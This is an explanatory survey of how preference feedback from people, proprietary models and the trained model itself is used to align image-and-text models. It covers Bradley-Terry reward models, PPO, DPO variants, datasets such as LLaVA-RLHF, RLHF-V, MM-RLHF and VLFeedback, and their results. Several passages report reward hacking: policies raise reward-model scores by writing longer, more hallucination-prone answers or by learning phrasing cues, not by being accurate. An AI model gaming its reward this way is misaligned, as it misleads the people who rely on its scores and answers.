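# Human, Proprietary-Model and Self-Generated Feedback for Aligning Multimodal Models: Cost, Scale and Label Quality

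## How preference feedback trains a model that sees images

Multimodal models that take in images or video and reply in text can describe a photograph, read a chart or answer questions about a scene. Developers first pretrain them on captioned images to connect visual input to language, then use instruction tuning to teach them to imitate good example answers. A further stage trains them on preferences, which are judgments that one answer is better than another. In their 2025 survey, *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues wrote that most multimodal models had so far skipped this stage. By May 2026, An, Lu and colleagues' *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* treated it as an ordinary part of training.

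Researchers first used multimodal preference training to address hallucinations, which are statements in an answer that the image does not support. Instruction tuning gives a model examples of what to say but few examples of what to leave out, while preference data provides both.

The method is older than these models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which behavior was better. They trained a neural network to predict the choices and used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Researchers at the time called this preference-based reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the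 later name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to work from 2021 and 2022.

The term RLAIF, which replaces the "human" in RLHF with "AI", comes from *Constitutional AI* by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022). At Anthropic, they had a language model pick the less harmful of two answers by consulting a short list of written principles, but people still labelled helpfulness. Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that AI labels could match human ones on text-only tasks. Writers on multimodal models now use RLHF and RLAIF loosely for any training on human or AI preferences, including methods without reinforcement learning.

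### One pair, three objectives

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA-RLHF in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* and describe it as the first large multimodal model trained with RLHF. In one test, they asked for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the image shows the motorcycle parked at the side of a road with no rider. LLaVA, the open model they built on, answered that the rider is a woman. If a second answer said that nobody is on the motorcycle, a labeler (the person or model that decides which answer is better) could easily choose between the two.

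The result is a preference pair: an image $I$, a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ ("nobody is riding it") and a rejected answer $y_l$ ("a woman"). Training can use the pair in two ways.

The older route begins with a reward model. This is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new final layer, so that it outputs a single number $r(I,x,y)$ for an answer $y$. To get from scores to choices, researchers borrow the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which also resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. It makes the probability that a labeler picks one answer depend only on the difference between the two scores:

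$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid I,x) = \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training then adjusts the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing

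$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(I,x,y_w) - r_\phi(I,x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the data. If the reward model puts the true answer about the motorcycle 2 points ahead, the pair contributes a loss of 0.13. If it puts the imaginary woman 2 points ahead, the loss is 2.13, and the parameters move a good deal further.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy, meaning the model in training, writes new answers to images and prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

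$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(I,x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)\big)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability to every possible answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and the constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy can start producing answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. Getting high scores this way is called reward hacking, and images make it easier. Sun and colleagues started their reward model from the same instruction-tuned model as the policy, and they found that it sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations. A reward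 model that misreads an image in the same way as the policy may well give a good score to an answer that includes the imaginary rider.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about the objective above: for any reward, one can write down the best possible policy, which is the reference model's probabilities multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to one. They turned that equation round to express the reward through the policy:

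$$r(I,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)} + \beta \log Z(I,x)$$

The rescaling term $Z$ is a sum over all possible answers, far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers in a pair, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference in reward, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone (the original is for text; multimodal versions just add the image):

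$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid I,x)}\right)\right]$$

At the first step the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the motorcycle pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of "nobody is riding it" and halves that of "a woman". With $\beta$ at 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order.

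The loss rewards only the gap between the answers, so both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected one falls faster. A policy can also sometimes widen the gap without using the picture, by learning which phrases tend to appear in preferred answers. The survey by Yu and colleagues describes a variant, mDPO, that adds a term to counter each problem.

DPO and its variants dominate the multimodal work in that survey, largely because they take little compute and train stably. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that carefully tuned PPO can beat DPO on harder preference data, especially where the policy gains from trying new answers. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, also describe rewards based on fixed rules rather than preferences. Rules work well when a program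 can check the answer, as in locating an object or winning a card game, but there is no such simple check for an open-ended description of a street.

The three objectives are the same regardless of who chose $y_w$. If the two labels on the motorcycle pair were swapped, the same arithmetic would teach the model to report riders who are not there. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the move to AI labels as replacing a person's probability of preferring an answer with a model's. Experiments are needed to determine how closely the two probabilities match and how the labeling model's errors affect the policy.

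### Why images make labeling harder

The contractors in the 2017 study only had to watch two short clips, and they took three to five seconds per comparison. Someone who compares two descriptions of a photograph has to read both and check each claim against the picture. Sun and colleagues instructed crowdworkers to decide first which answer had fewer hallucinations given the image, and to consider helpfulness only if the answers tied.

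Long answers are hard to compare because they mix true claims with false ones. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao et al., 2023) had annotators correct the answers of an open model called Muffin. The corrected answers averaged 64 words, with between two and three corrected passages in each. On a test with human checkers, Muffin hallucinated in 74.7% of its answers. If such a model writes both answers in a pair, both will contain an error in at least about half of all pairs. The labeler then has to decide whether, for example, an invented chair is worse than a wrong count of people, and annotators often disagree. Even a clear choice may not help much, because if both answers misread a clock, choosing the less wrong one does not provide the correct time.

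The motorcycle is a small example of the same problem. After preference training, LLaVA-RLHF correctly answered that the image shows only a parked motorcycle, but added that the rider could be a man or a woman. Sun and colleagues present this answer as an improvement, and it is, but a hurried labeler could mark it right or wrong.

Hallucinations also tend to be plausible. Yu and colleagues note that many models report a person whenever the picture shows a street. They also found that LLaVA-1.5, a successor to LLaVA, hallucinated the ten objects most common in living rooms at an average rate of 25.2% across all test images and 41.8% in pictures of living rooms. A labeler who skims will probably expect the same furniture, and a labeling model trained on similar data is probably even more prone to this bias.

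The RLHF-V paper offers a way to think about what any label carries. It splits the difference $Y$ between a chosen and a rejected answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the true preference, which a labeler is supposed to reward. In the motorcycle pair, it is the absence of an invented rider. $Y_s$ is a shallow bias that correlates with the chosen answers but is unrelated to why people prefer them. For instance, chosen answers throughout the dataset might use the word "appears" more often. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording, such as "parked by the road" in one answer and "standing at the roadside" in the other.

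Random differences in wording favor no particular direction, so they slow learning and raise the number of pairs needed. Shallow bias is consistent, so a policy that picks it up can raise its reward by saying "appears" more often while still inventing riders. Length has a similar effect. Sun and colleagues saw answers grow wordier under RLHF and noted that users and automatic judges may like that, but they found that longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations, so they added a length penalty. The formula shows that a label can be right about the motorcycle and still teach something unwanted, but it is best used as a guide to designing data, since the RLHF-V study did not measure the three terms separately.

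### Who writes the answers and who labels them

A dataset described as "GPT-4V data" might contain answers written by GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with vision, or answers that other models wrote and GPT-4V only judged. The choice of which model writes the answers and the choice of which model judges them have separate effects.

Who writes the training answers matters even when no one compares them. In a side experiment, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their finished RLHF-V model on 1,200 image descriptions written by GPT-4V. The model began to mention 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its answers with hallucinations rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. They attribute this to the smaller model having learned to give details it could not see. The writer also matters in DPO, which assumes that the reference model produced both answers. When the answers come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues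 advise first training the reference model on the chosen ones to reduce the mismatch. Pairs whose answers the policy wrote itself are called on-policy data.

Labels come from five kinds of source. Paid people can rank, correct or score answers, as they did for LLaVA-RLHF, RLHF-V and the later MM-RLHF. A proprietary model can score answers through its maker's paid service, as GPT-4V did for VLFeedback. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did the same for RLAIF-V. The policy can also judge its own answers, as in SIMA, which is called self-labelling. Lastly, developers can construct a pair so that they know in advance which answer is worse. For part of MMPR, they produced the worse answer by cutting off a model's answer midway and having the model finish it without the image.

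The survey lists writer and labeler separately for each public dataset, and the combinations vary widely:

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the answers | Who labeled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 10,000 | The instruction-tuned policy | People |
| RLHF-V | 1,400 | Muffin, with human corrections | People |
| MM-RLHF | 120,000 | Proprietary and open-weight models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People |
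| VLFeedback | 80,000 | 12 models | GPT-4V |
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 3 models | 2 open-weight models |
| SIMA | 17,000 | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 |
| MMPR | 3.25 million | InternVL2-8B | Automatic pipeline |

MM-RLHF counts as human feedback, although proprietary models wrote some of its answers. In RLHF-V, annotators write the chosen answer as they label, by correcting false phrases. So when one dataset trains a better model than another, the difference may not be due to who labeled the data.

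### The measures

Most studies judge the trained model by how often it hallucinates, and a few tests recur:

- Object HalBench asks for detailed descriptions of 300 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have labeled the objects, and reports the share of answers that name an absent object and the share of all object mentions that are false.
- CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image captions, is the metric behind those two rates.
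- MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open-ended questions about images, and GPT-4 grades each answer against a human-written one and a list of objects in the picture.
- MHumanEval, from the RLHF-V study, takes 146 prompts from Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench and has people mark every hallucinated passage.
- AMBER checks descriptions and yes/no answers against human annotations of each image, without a language model as judge.

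These tests can disagree. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4's verdicts on MMHal-Bench unreliable because the written notes it worked from left out much of what was in the pictures, so they used human checkers to measure the hallucination rate. Hallucination rates also favor models that give less detailed answers. On Object HalBench, RLHF-V named an absent object in 12.2% of answers and the larger GPT-4V did so in 13.6%, but GPT-4V's answers mentioned about twice as many objects.

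Two further benchmarks test the judge:

- VL-RewardBench collects deliberately hard cases for multimodal models that act as judges, and *VL-RewardBench* (2024) reports results for 16 of them.
- Multimodal RewardBench, from Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, holds 5,211 expert-labeled pairs in six domains, including reasoning and safety, and counts how often a judge picks the answer the experts chose. Guessing would score 50%, and the best models of early 2025 scored 72%.

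## Human annotators: rankings, corrections and detailed scores

Ranking two answers takes the least work per item of the tasks developers give human labelers. Correcting an answer, or scoring several answers on multiple criteria with written reasons, takes more work but provides more information per label.

### Rankings: LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues started with 10,000 conversations about images that they had kept out of instruction tuning. Their instruction-tuned model generated new versions of the last answer in each conversation, and crowdworkers chose between them, at a total cost of about $3,000. The instructions ranked honesty, including admitting uncertainty, above helpfulness. The researchers trained a single reward model on all the choices, with no information about whether a worker picked an answer because it invented nothing or because it was more useful.

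Reinforcement learning then used another 50,000 conversations, along with 22,000 questions with known answers. Sun and colleagues compared several versions of a policy with 7 billion parameters (7B) on four tests. The table gives the scores, and higher is better on all four. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates each answer relative to one by a text-only GPT-4. MMHal-Bench penalizes hallucinations, MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and POPE consists of questions about whether particular objects are in the picture.

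| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 | 82.7 |
| RLHF with a 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 | 82.7 |
| RLHF with a 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 | 82.7 |
| The same, with added facts and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 | 81.5 |

Plain RLHF raised GPT-4's ratings of the answers but did not reduce hallucinations. Sun and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking: the policy got higher scores from the weak reward model by writing longer answers rather than more accurate ones. A larger reward model did not fix the problem. Another common remedy is to collect new human labels each time the policy starts exploiting the reward model in a new way, but they considered this expensive and saw no guarantee that more labels would help the reward model interpret images better.

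Instead they gave the reward model text that people had already written, a method they call Factually Augmented RLHF. Along with the image, question and answer, the reward model receives five human-written captions of the image, or three written explanations for questions from the A-OKVQA dataset. It receives these texts both when it trains on the 10,000 rankings and when it scores new answers, but the policy is not given the captions. If five captions describe a parked motorcycle and none mentions a rider, the reward model can mark down an answer that invents one, even when it misreads the image.

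Two fixed rules supplement the learned reward. One is the length penalty, and the other penalizes the policy for picking the wrong option in a yes/no or multiple-choice question.

The last row of the table combines the captions with the two rules. The MMHal-Bench score finally rises, and MMBench recovers most of its loss. Because Sun and colleagues applied these changes together, the comparison does not show which mattered most. It does show that the rankings alone were not enough, since every RLHF run used the same number of them. The method also needs images that someone has already captioned, and captions leave things out. A reward model that relies on them may treat a true but unmentioned detail as made up.

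The larger 13B policy also improved on MMBench, from 57.5 to 60.1, which Sun and colleagues took as a sign that preference training would not damage the general abilities of bigger models. As a cheaper alternative, they used the reward model to discard the worst-scoring instruction data and fine-tuned LLaVA on the rest. This raised LLaVA-Bench by less than one point and left the other tests largely unchanged. One reason they suggest is that a model trained only on good examples never learns which of its own statements are wrong.

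### Corrections: RLHF-V

Yu and colleagues used far fewer items but asked annotators to do more work on each. The annotators rewrote only the false passages in Muffin's answers to 1,400 prompts, correcting an average of 2.65 passages per answer. Wrong or invented objects account for 41.2% of the corrections, wrong positions for 20.3% and wrong numbers for 16.5%. The rest concern attributes, actions and other details.

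The original answer becomes the rejected response and the corrected version becomes the chosen one. The two differ only in the corrected passages, so they show little of the shallow bias and random variation in wording found in pairs of independently written answers. The annotator also supplies the right content, such as the correct time on a misread clock, which a ranking of two wrong answers cannot provide.

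Ordinary DPO makes poor use of this precision. It computes the log-probability of an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of all its tokens (words or pieces of words), so a corrected word counts no more than any other. Yu and colleagues therefore gave corrected tokens extra weight, in a variant they call dense direct preference optimization:

$$\log \pi(y\mid I,x)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid I,x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid I,x,y_{<i})\right]$$

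Here $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $y_c$ is the set of tokens in corrected passages, and $y_{<i}$ is everything before token $i$. The weight $\gamma$ is greater than 1; Yu and colleagues set it to 5. Dividing by $N=|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|$ turns the sum into a weighted average, so the score doesn't depend mainly on the answer's length. In an answer of 60 tokens with 6 corrected ones, the corrected tokens have 10% of the weight in an ordinary sum but 36% in the weighted average. This average replaces the log-probability in the DPO loss, for both the policy and the reference model.

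Training RLHF-V took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. On Object HalBench, the share of answers that named an absent object fell from 50.5% for Muffin to 12.2% for RLHF-V. The share for LLaVA-RLHF, which used about seven times as many labels, was 38.1%.

That comparison overstates the benefit of corrections, because the two models were built on different base models. RLHF-V used Muffin, which has the BEiT-3 image encoder and the first version of the language model Vicuna. LLaVA-RLHF used LLaVA, with a different image encoder and a later Vicuna. The original LLaVA scored 63.0% on the same test, which was already worse than Muffin. From these starting points, RLHF-V improved by 38 points and LLaVA-RLHF by 25.

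Even the 38 points did not all come from the corrections. Before preference training, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with human answers. They measured the stages separately on MHumanEval:

| Stage | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7% |
| After fine-tuning on VQAv2 | 65.1% |
| With corrections and ordinary DPO | 57.5% |
| With corrections and weighted DPO | 55.5% |

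Half of the improvement came before the model was trained on any corrections. The extra weight on corrected tokens accounts for two points, or about three answers out of 146, and the version without it made fewer errors with numbers. The weighting is sensible, but these results are weak evidence that it helps.

A better test of correcting against ranking kept the base model, Muffin, fixed. Yu and colleagues replaced their own data with 2,200 LLaVA-RLHF rankings about hallucination, and found that about 200 corrections lowered the hallucination rate as much as all of those rankings. This supports the claim that models learn more from a correction than from a ranking. However, the corrections still had an advantage because they addressed Muffin's own mistakes, while the ranked answers came from LLaVA's tuned model. When Yu and colleagues applied their data to LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell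 by only 5.9% in relative terms, which suggests that it matters a good deal whether the model being trained wrote the answers.

The corrections did help reduce plausible but invented details. In the test with common objects in living rooms, RLHF-V's hallucination rate was 8.0%, against 34.5% for LLaVA-RLHF. On LLaVA-Bench, RLHF-V's conversation score rose, but its score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and its score for complex reasoning fell from 97.7 to 91.6. Yu and colleagues describe its helpfulness as comparable to Muffin's. Labels that only remove errors do little to train a model to be more thorough.

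### Scores, ranks and written reasons: MM-RLHF

Both 2023 projects concentrated on hallucinations. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined whether human preferences could improve a multimodal model more broadly. They began with 10 million examples, grouped the images by similarity and sampled from each group to get a varied set of 29,997 queries. About 24,000 of these concern ordinary images, 4,235 concern videos and 1,999 test safety.

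Four models answered each image or safety query: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open-weight models with 72 billion parameters. Three models answered the video queries. More than 50 annotators then worked for two months under eight experts, who checked quality and sent poor work back for relabeling. For each answer, an annotator did the following:

1. Score its faithfulness to the image, its helpfulness and its ethics, each on a five-step scale.
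2. Write a short reason for the scores.
3. Rank it against the other answers and explain the ranking.

Four answers ranked without ties yield six pairs, and the whole set contains about 120,000.

Tied answers normally can't form a preference pair, since one answer must be better than the other. If all the answers were equally bad, the annotator wrote a correct one, which became the chosen answer. If they were equally good, the annotator made a rejected answer by adding an error to one of them, either a wrong option for a multiple-choice question or a false detail in a longer text. Writing a correct answer is especially useful where every model fails. Zhang and colleagues describe a geometry problem that does not give enough information to find the length it asks for. GPT-4o, applying the same ranking criteria, ranked one of the wrong attempts first, while the human annotators pointed out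 that the problem had no solution.

The training method, MM-DPO, uses every pair with different ranks but treats clear-cut pairs as more important. A reward model trained on the same human labels scores both answers, and the margin $\delta$ between the scores sets the constant $\beta$ in the DPO loss:

$$\beta(\delta)=\beta_{\text{ori}}\left(1+w\left(1-e^{-k\delta}\right)\right)$$

With the default values, $\beta_{\text{ori}}=0.1$ and $w=k=0.5$, a margin of 2 gives a $\beta$ of about 0.13, and $\beta$ never exceeds 0.15 however large the margin. This cap keeps a few extreme scores from dominating training. Zhang and colleagues first tried a technique from text-only work that infers the quality of a pair from the policy itself, but the signal was too unreliable.

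The largest model they trained was LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a successor to LLaVA. The table shows some of the tests with the largest gains, followed by hallucination measures and tests where performance got worse.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WildVision, wins against a reference model | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| LLaVA-Bench, questions about varied images | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | 62.3% | 69.3% |
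| Average failure rate on safety tests (lower is better) | 40.2% | 13.9% |
| Descriptions that name an absent object (lower is better) | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (lower is better) | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| AI2D, science diagrams | 81.4% | 81.2% |
| RealWorldQA, everyday scenes | 66.4% | 65.8% |
| MME-RealWorld, high-resolution images, English | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| Identifying dangerous objects and risks | 82.0% | 76.0% |
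| Success of targeted image attacks (lower is better) | 37.0% | 40.0% |

The gains in conversation and safety are large. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers of earlier models had not trained for either. Most gains in general knowledge and video understanding were well under one percentage point. Scores on high-resolution tests fell slightly, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small number of very detailed images in the data. The drop in identifying risks is harder to explain, since the model also became much better at refusing harmful requests.

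The hallucination results are modest for such a large labeling effort. On MMHal-Bench, the model hallucinated in 37 of 96 answers both before and after training, although its average grade from GPT-4o rose from 3.22 to 4.08. LLaVA-RLHF had shown a similar split between general appeal and accuracy two years earlier.

People made the choices in MM-RLHF, but other models also influenced the result. A 7B model that learns to favor answers by GPT-4o and Claude is partly learning to write like much stronger models. The annotators' reasons were accurate but terse, so GPT-4o expanded them, with instructions not to add speculation. The reward model, which learns to write a critique before giving a score, gained more from the longer versions. GPT-4o also graded the conversation tests on which the model improved most, and it may favor answers that resemble its own. Zhang and colleagues did not train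 on the same answers with labels from another source, so their main results cannot separate the value of the human judgments from the value of the answers.

### Votes from public arenas

Public arenas collect preferences from people who, unlike paid annotators, receive no instructions. A visitor uploads an image, asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. *WildVision* (2024) describes an early arena of this kind, where voters can also give reasons and learn the models' names afterwards. Its public dataset has about 10,000 votes.

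*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) released 30,000 such votes from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing AI models. They come from 14,031 users between February and September 2024, cover 17 models and include conversations in 90 languages. The release also includes another 200,000 conversations without votes. The questions are closer to real use than those in most annotation projects, and many are about homework, diagrams and text in images. Users' votes agreed with experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another.

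However, nobody tells the voters to check for hallucinations. Chou and colleagues added features such as length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model to measure how well style predicted the votes. Length had by far the strongest effect, with a coefficient of 0.46 for image-description requests but only 0.19 for homework. A voter can compare a homework answer with a known solution, but a longer description may look better because it mentions more. Since Sun and colleagues found that longer answers contained more hallucinations, a model trained on raw arena votes could easily learn to write longer answers that hallucinate more. Chou and colleagues also removed images with human faces to protect privacy, so the released votes are probably a poor guide to how models should describe people.

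### Other human-labeled sets since 2024

Several later projects combine rankings with corrections or written comments. For *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected 200,000 annotated examples across text, images, audio and video. Annotators scored each answer from 0 to 3 on criteria such as following the prompt and richness of information, then wrote a critique and suggested improvements. Proprietary models such as GPT-4o took part in the annotation, so the labels come from both people and AI, although the paper calls them human preference data.

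The written comments proved more useful than the choices. Ji and colleagues trained a feedback model on the comments, had the policy revise its own answers using that model's feedback, and paired each revision with the original. They then compared DPO on these new pairs with DPO on an equal number of annotated choices. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, training on the choices lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 90.0 to 88.2, while training on the new pairs raised it to 97.4. The gap was much smaller for the 13B version, which scored 98.4 with the choices and 100.3 with the new pairs. As with RLHF-V, part of the advantage may arise because the policy itself wrote the answers in the new pairs, while a mixture of models wrote the annotated ones.

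The same group built a safety dataset, BeaverTails-V, with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, because a refusal can be safe but useless and a single preference label would hide that difference. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered answers to 32,000 prompts and used a safety scale from −3 to 3, on which a bare refusal gets 0 or 1 and a refusal with a helpful warning gets more. The paper's full title mentions human feedback, but its account of the annotation begins with earlier evidence that GPT-4o labels as accurately as people do, so the title is not enough to establish that the labels are purely human.

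Companies also collect human preferences for their own models, usually without releasing them. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) trained its reward model partly on about 50,000 in-house comparisons in which annotators judged the correctness and reasoning of models' answers. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained on text-only and image-text preferences. Apple used the model to reward general helpfulness, and used fixed rules for mathematics and visual reasoning.

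ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a process that uses all three kinds of labor. Annotators rate several answers on a five-step scale, then pick one that needs little editing and correct it. They start from a ranking produced by an existing reward model, which saves time but may bias them toward that ranking. The report advises against planting errors, as MM-RLHF's annotators did to break ties, citing studies in which reward models learned to recognize traces of editing and then did poorly on ordinary answers. The same objection could apply to RLHF-V, whose pairs also consist of an original and an edited version, although its results on Object HalBench suggest that the policy learned more than how to spot an edit.

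By 2026, researchers were using models to decide how much human attention each example should get. *CropReward* (2026) is about cropping photographs, but its method would also work for written answers. Twenty graduate students labeled 106,995 pairs of crops. Five models voted on each pair first, and their votes determined only how many students would look at it: two if the models were unanimous, four if they mostly agreed and six if they were split. The students did not see the votes and made every final decision. Unlike ByteDance's proposed rankings, this saves work without showing people an answer first. However, it assumes that a pair is easy if all the models agree, and models that share a blind spot will agree on a wrong answer.

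Some of the newest human labels are used for testing rather than training. For *You Only Judge Once* (2026), people ranked eight answers to each of 240 real user questions. The answers came from models as different as GPT-5 and the early LLaVA. Each full ranking contains 28 pairs, so the set yields up to 6,720 comparisons.

For training, researchers often reuse older sets. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (October 2026) used 30,000 pairs from Align Anything and 9,369 from BeaverTails-V. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) merged seven sets, four of them with mainly human labels (VisionArena, WildVision, RLHF-V and MM-RLHF), into a pool of 414,200 pairs. They then had three large open-weight models judge every pair, and kept the 77.6% on which all three agreed with the existing label. This filter removes careless votes, but it also removes any pair on which a person noticed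 something that one of the models missed.

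## Proprietary models as labelers

*Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4V instead of people to judge answers, in order to collect a larger and more varied set of preferences than those behind LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V. The dataset is called VLFeedback, and the model trained on it is called Silkie.

The first version of the dataset in *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) had 80,258 instructions, which are questions or requests about an image, from nine existing datasets. Few of them invited harmful answers, so the researchers added 2,127 designed to elicit political or racial bias, help with CAPTCHAs or other unsafe replies, for a total of about 82,400. Some instructions concern medical images or documents full of text, and some contain misleading questions. About half come from two datasets in which ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote the instructions from text descriptions of the images,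 so OpenAI's models produced many of the instructions as well as the labels.

For each instruction, the researchers randomly chose at least four models from a pool of 12 and had each write an answer. The pool consisted of GPT-4V itself and 11 open models of the time, including LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and two versions of LLaVA-RLHF. GPT-4V then received the image, the instruction and four answers in a single request, which kept the cost below half a cent per instruction. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics (safety, privacy, fairness and harm), and briefly explained each rating.

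### From scores to pairs

One instruction asks whether there is an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. The first two rows below show real answers and the ratings GPT-4V gave them. The last two are invented to complete the set of four.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Faithfulness | Ethics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: there is no such clock | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| B: yes, on the right | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.67 |
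| C (invented) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.67 |
| D (invented) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.67 |

Li and colleagues average the three ratings and compare each pair of answers. Here, A beats B, C and D, and C beats B and D. B and D tie, so they drop that pair and keep the other five. If every instruction had four answers and no ties, the dataset would hold about 494,000 pairs. It holds 399,400, so roughly a fifth of the comparisons were probably ties.

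Averaging the ratings loses information. B scores two points lower than D for faithfulness to the image but two points higher for helpfulness, so the differences cancel out in the average. DPO also uses only which answer won, so A's narrow win over C counts as much as its clear win over D. Most answers get high marks for ethics, so helpfulness and faithfulness decide most pairs, and those two ratings tend to be correlated. In another example, GPT-4V marked an answer's mention of a calf as an error and gave the answer 1 for both, so the same supposed error counted twice.

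The clock pair is also mislabeled. Everyone who checked it agreed that the clock is there, so training on this pair teaches the policy to deny something visible. GPT-4V also gave full marks for helpfulness to two contradictory answers. Overall, its choices matched people's in 76% of sampled pairs, about as often as people agreed with one another.

### What the training did

Li and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on these pairs. The resulting model, Silkie, beat the original on all six of their main tests. Its MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.89 to 3.02, even though its average answer grew from 22 to 27 words. It also improved from 35.9 to 37.4 on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions, and from 40.0 to 42.5 on MathVista, a test of mathematics with figures. The largest gains were in reading text, recognizing artworks and reasoning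 about code. Simple skills such as naming colors and positions improved less.

To test whether GPT-4V's ratings mattered, the researchers trained two control models on answer pairs labeled by fixed rules instead of ratings. They always marked the longest answer as better for the first model and GPT-4V's own answer as better for the second. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on answers that GPT-4V wrote. The table shows the results on MME perception, which has yes/no questions about images, and on MM-Vet, which has open-ended questions with answers graded by GPT-4.

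| Training of Qwen-VL-Chat | MME perception | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1439.1 | 45.7 |
| DPO, longest answer always preferred | 1333.5 | 46.8 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer always preferred | 1210.0 | 45.9 |
| Fine-tuning on ShareGPT4V, a separate set of GPT-4V captions | 1527.4 | 45.9 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4V's answers in VLFeedback | 1582.5 | 50.7 |
| DPO on GPT-4V's ratings (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 49.9 |

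Neither control performs nearly as well as Silkie, so Silkie's gains did not come merely from preferring longer answers or GPT-4V's answers. The exact size of the controls' losses is less informative, because the model that always preferred GPT-4V tended to give detailed replies where MME requires a yes or no, and some of its drop is due to format. In the 2023 version, Li and colleagues reported a small improvement for the GPT-4V control, from 1440.5 to 1460.9, while the longest-answer control fell to 1393.8.

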